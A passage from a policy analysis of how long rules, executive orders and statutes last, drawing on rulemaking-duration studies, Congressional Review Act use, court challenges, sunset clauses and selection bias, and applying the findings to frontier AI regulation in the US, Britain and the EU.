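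However, counting rules treats easy and difficult ones alike. The Fish and Wildlife Service's output grew by more than 170%, largely because the Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave it the job of deciding which species to protect. Richard Pierce, a leading supporter of the ossification theory, replies in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that experts on individual agencies blame slow rulemaking for many serious problems. Both sides could be right if ordinary rules move quickly and important ones do not. The figures on duration support that reading:

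- The Cato Institute puts the median rulemaking at 13 months, but about a decade for four rules from the workplace safety agency.
- A Public Citizen study, summarised in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), found that an economically significant rule takes about two and a half years from its first listing in the government's regulatory agenda. The average at the Environmental Protection Agency was almost four years.
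- In 2009 GAO found an average of about four years for 16 rules that it examined closely, with a range from about one year to nearly 14.

These studies do not all measure from the same starting point, and GAO's 16 cases may not be typical. A rule on frontier AI would probably take closer to the second and third estimates than to the first, because it would be new and contested. If so, an administration that began work on the rule in its second year could easily finish in its last months, when the rule would be vulnerable to repeal under the Congressional Review Act.

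Congress can shorten the time agencies take to finish rules. *A Race for the Regs*, which uses data from 1997 to 2014, found that agencies finish rules faster when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and faster still when a statute sets a deadline.

### How often rules are cancelled or lose in court

Congress has used the Congressional Review Act only a few dozen times, while agencies issue hundreds of rules a year, so the average rule faces little risk of being cancelled unless it is issued in an administration's last months. The act suits opponents of regulation better than supporters, because its ban on "substantially the same" rules may stop a party from cancelling a weak rule and writing a stronger one. This may help explain why Biden signed only three resolutions under the act.

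Court challenges are a greater threat to rules. Law professor Stephen Johnson cites older studies in which courts invalidated 30% to 50% of the rules they reviewed. Those rates cover only rules that somebody thought worth challenging, so courts strike down a much smaller share of all rules.

Losing in court also seldom ends a policy. Yackee and Yackee describe William Jordan's study of 61 cases between 1985 and 1995 in which a federal appeals court in Washington sent a rule back to the agency. In all but five, the agency eventually got at least part of what it wanted, often by explaining the rule better.

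Those cases do not give a separate success rate for repeals. An agency that loses a case over a repeal can try again with better reasons, but the old rule may stay in force in the meantime, and an election may come before the agency finishes. After the government lost *State Farm*, the Transportation Department issued a new rule on airbags and automatic belts in 1984.

### Sunset and review clauses

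Some statutes contain a sunset clause, which ends a power or duty on a set date unless legislators renew it. A review clause only requires someone to report on how the law is working. Under a sunset clause, opponents can end the power or duty by blocking its renewal, so they don't need the votes for a repeal.

Statutory provisions with expiry dates have had widely different outcomes. Congress passed a ten-year ban on many semi-automatic weapons in 1994 and let it lapse in 2004. It also set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, but made most of them permanent in 2006. In Britain, the Coronavirus Act 2020 put a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers and required the Commons to vote on them every six months. MPs voted to continue them each time.

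Expiry dates often have little effect on spending. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, complains that federal programmes frequently keep receiving money after their statutory authority has lapsed. An expiry date would matter more for a duty on AI developers, because a company could not be fined for ignoring a duty that had expired. A clause requiring a review instead would keep the duty in force, but legislators could ignore the resulting report.

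### The selection problem

The figures on orders and statutes do not show how much the choice of vehicle matters, because presidents do not choose vehicles at random. A president often signs an order because Congress will not pass a bill. The subject is then already contested, and the next president might well want to reverse the policy whatever its legal form.

Suppose contested policies last 2 years and uncontested ones last 20, whether they are made by order or statute. If 80% of orders but only 20% of statutes are contested, orders will last 5.6 years on average (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20) and statutes 16.4 years (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 20). Statutes would last almost three times as long on average, even though the choice of vehicle had no effect.

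There is also a bias in the other direction, because many executive orders deal with routine matters that no later president has reason to change. These make orders as a group look more durable. Lowande and Poznansky leave out purely ceremonial orders and check whether their results hold across policy topics, but no statistical control fully captures how controversial a policy was.

Comparing an order and a statute on the same subject helps separate the effect of the legal vehicle from that of the subject. In 1984 Reagan introduced a restriction denying foreign aid to organisations abroad that provide abortions. Since then, Democratic presidents have lifted it and Republican presidents have reinstated it each time the White House changed party. The Helms Amendment, a 1973 statute that forbids using foreign aid to pay for abortion as a method of family planning, has stayed in force. Both policies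 concern abortion, on which the parties disagree, so the subject alone cannot explain the difference. But the Helms Amendment is narrower, which may have made it easier to tolerate, and one pair of policies is weak evidence.

### Applying the findings to AI and to parliamentary systems

Biden's reporting duty needed continuing enforcement, and the next president came from the other party. The research links both factors to revocation. Future AI orders may be less likely to be revoked if the parties remain less divided on testing than they are on climate or immigration. Trump revoked Biden's order but later set up his own review of frontier models, and members of both parties sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

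Survival studies provide less evidence about whether a duty remains useful, because they count a law as surviving until someone repeals or amends it. An outdated compute threshold could remain in law for 20 years and count as a success in the data.

The findings on American statutes apply poorly to Britain, where a government with a secure majority can repeal an Act without the other party's votes. For example, the coalition government that took office in May 2010 had repealed the Identity Cards Act 2006 by that December. In the United States, opponents of the Affordable Care Act won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2016 but failed to repeal it the following year. To last, a British frontier AI Act would therefore depend more on support from both main parties than a federal statute would.

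The EU's procedure makes laws at least as hard to repeal as they are in the United States. But it protects them less against amendment than against repeal, as the Omnibus showed.
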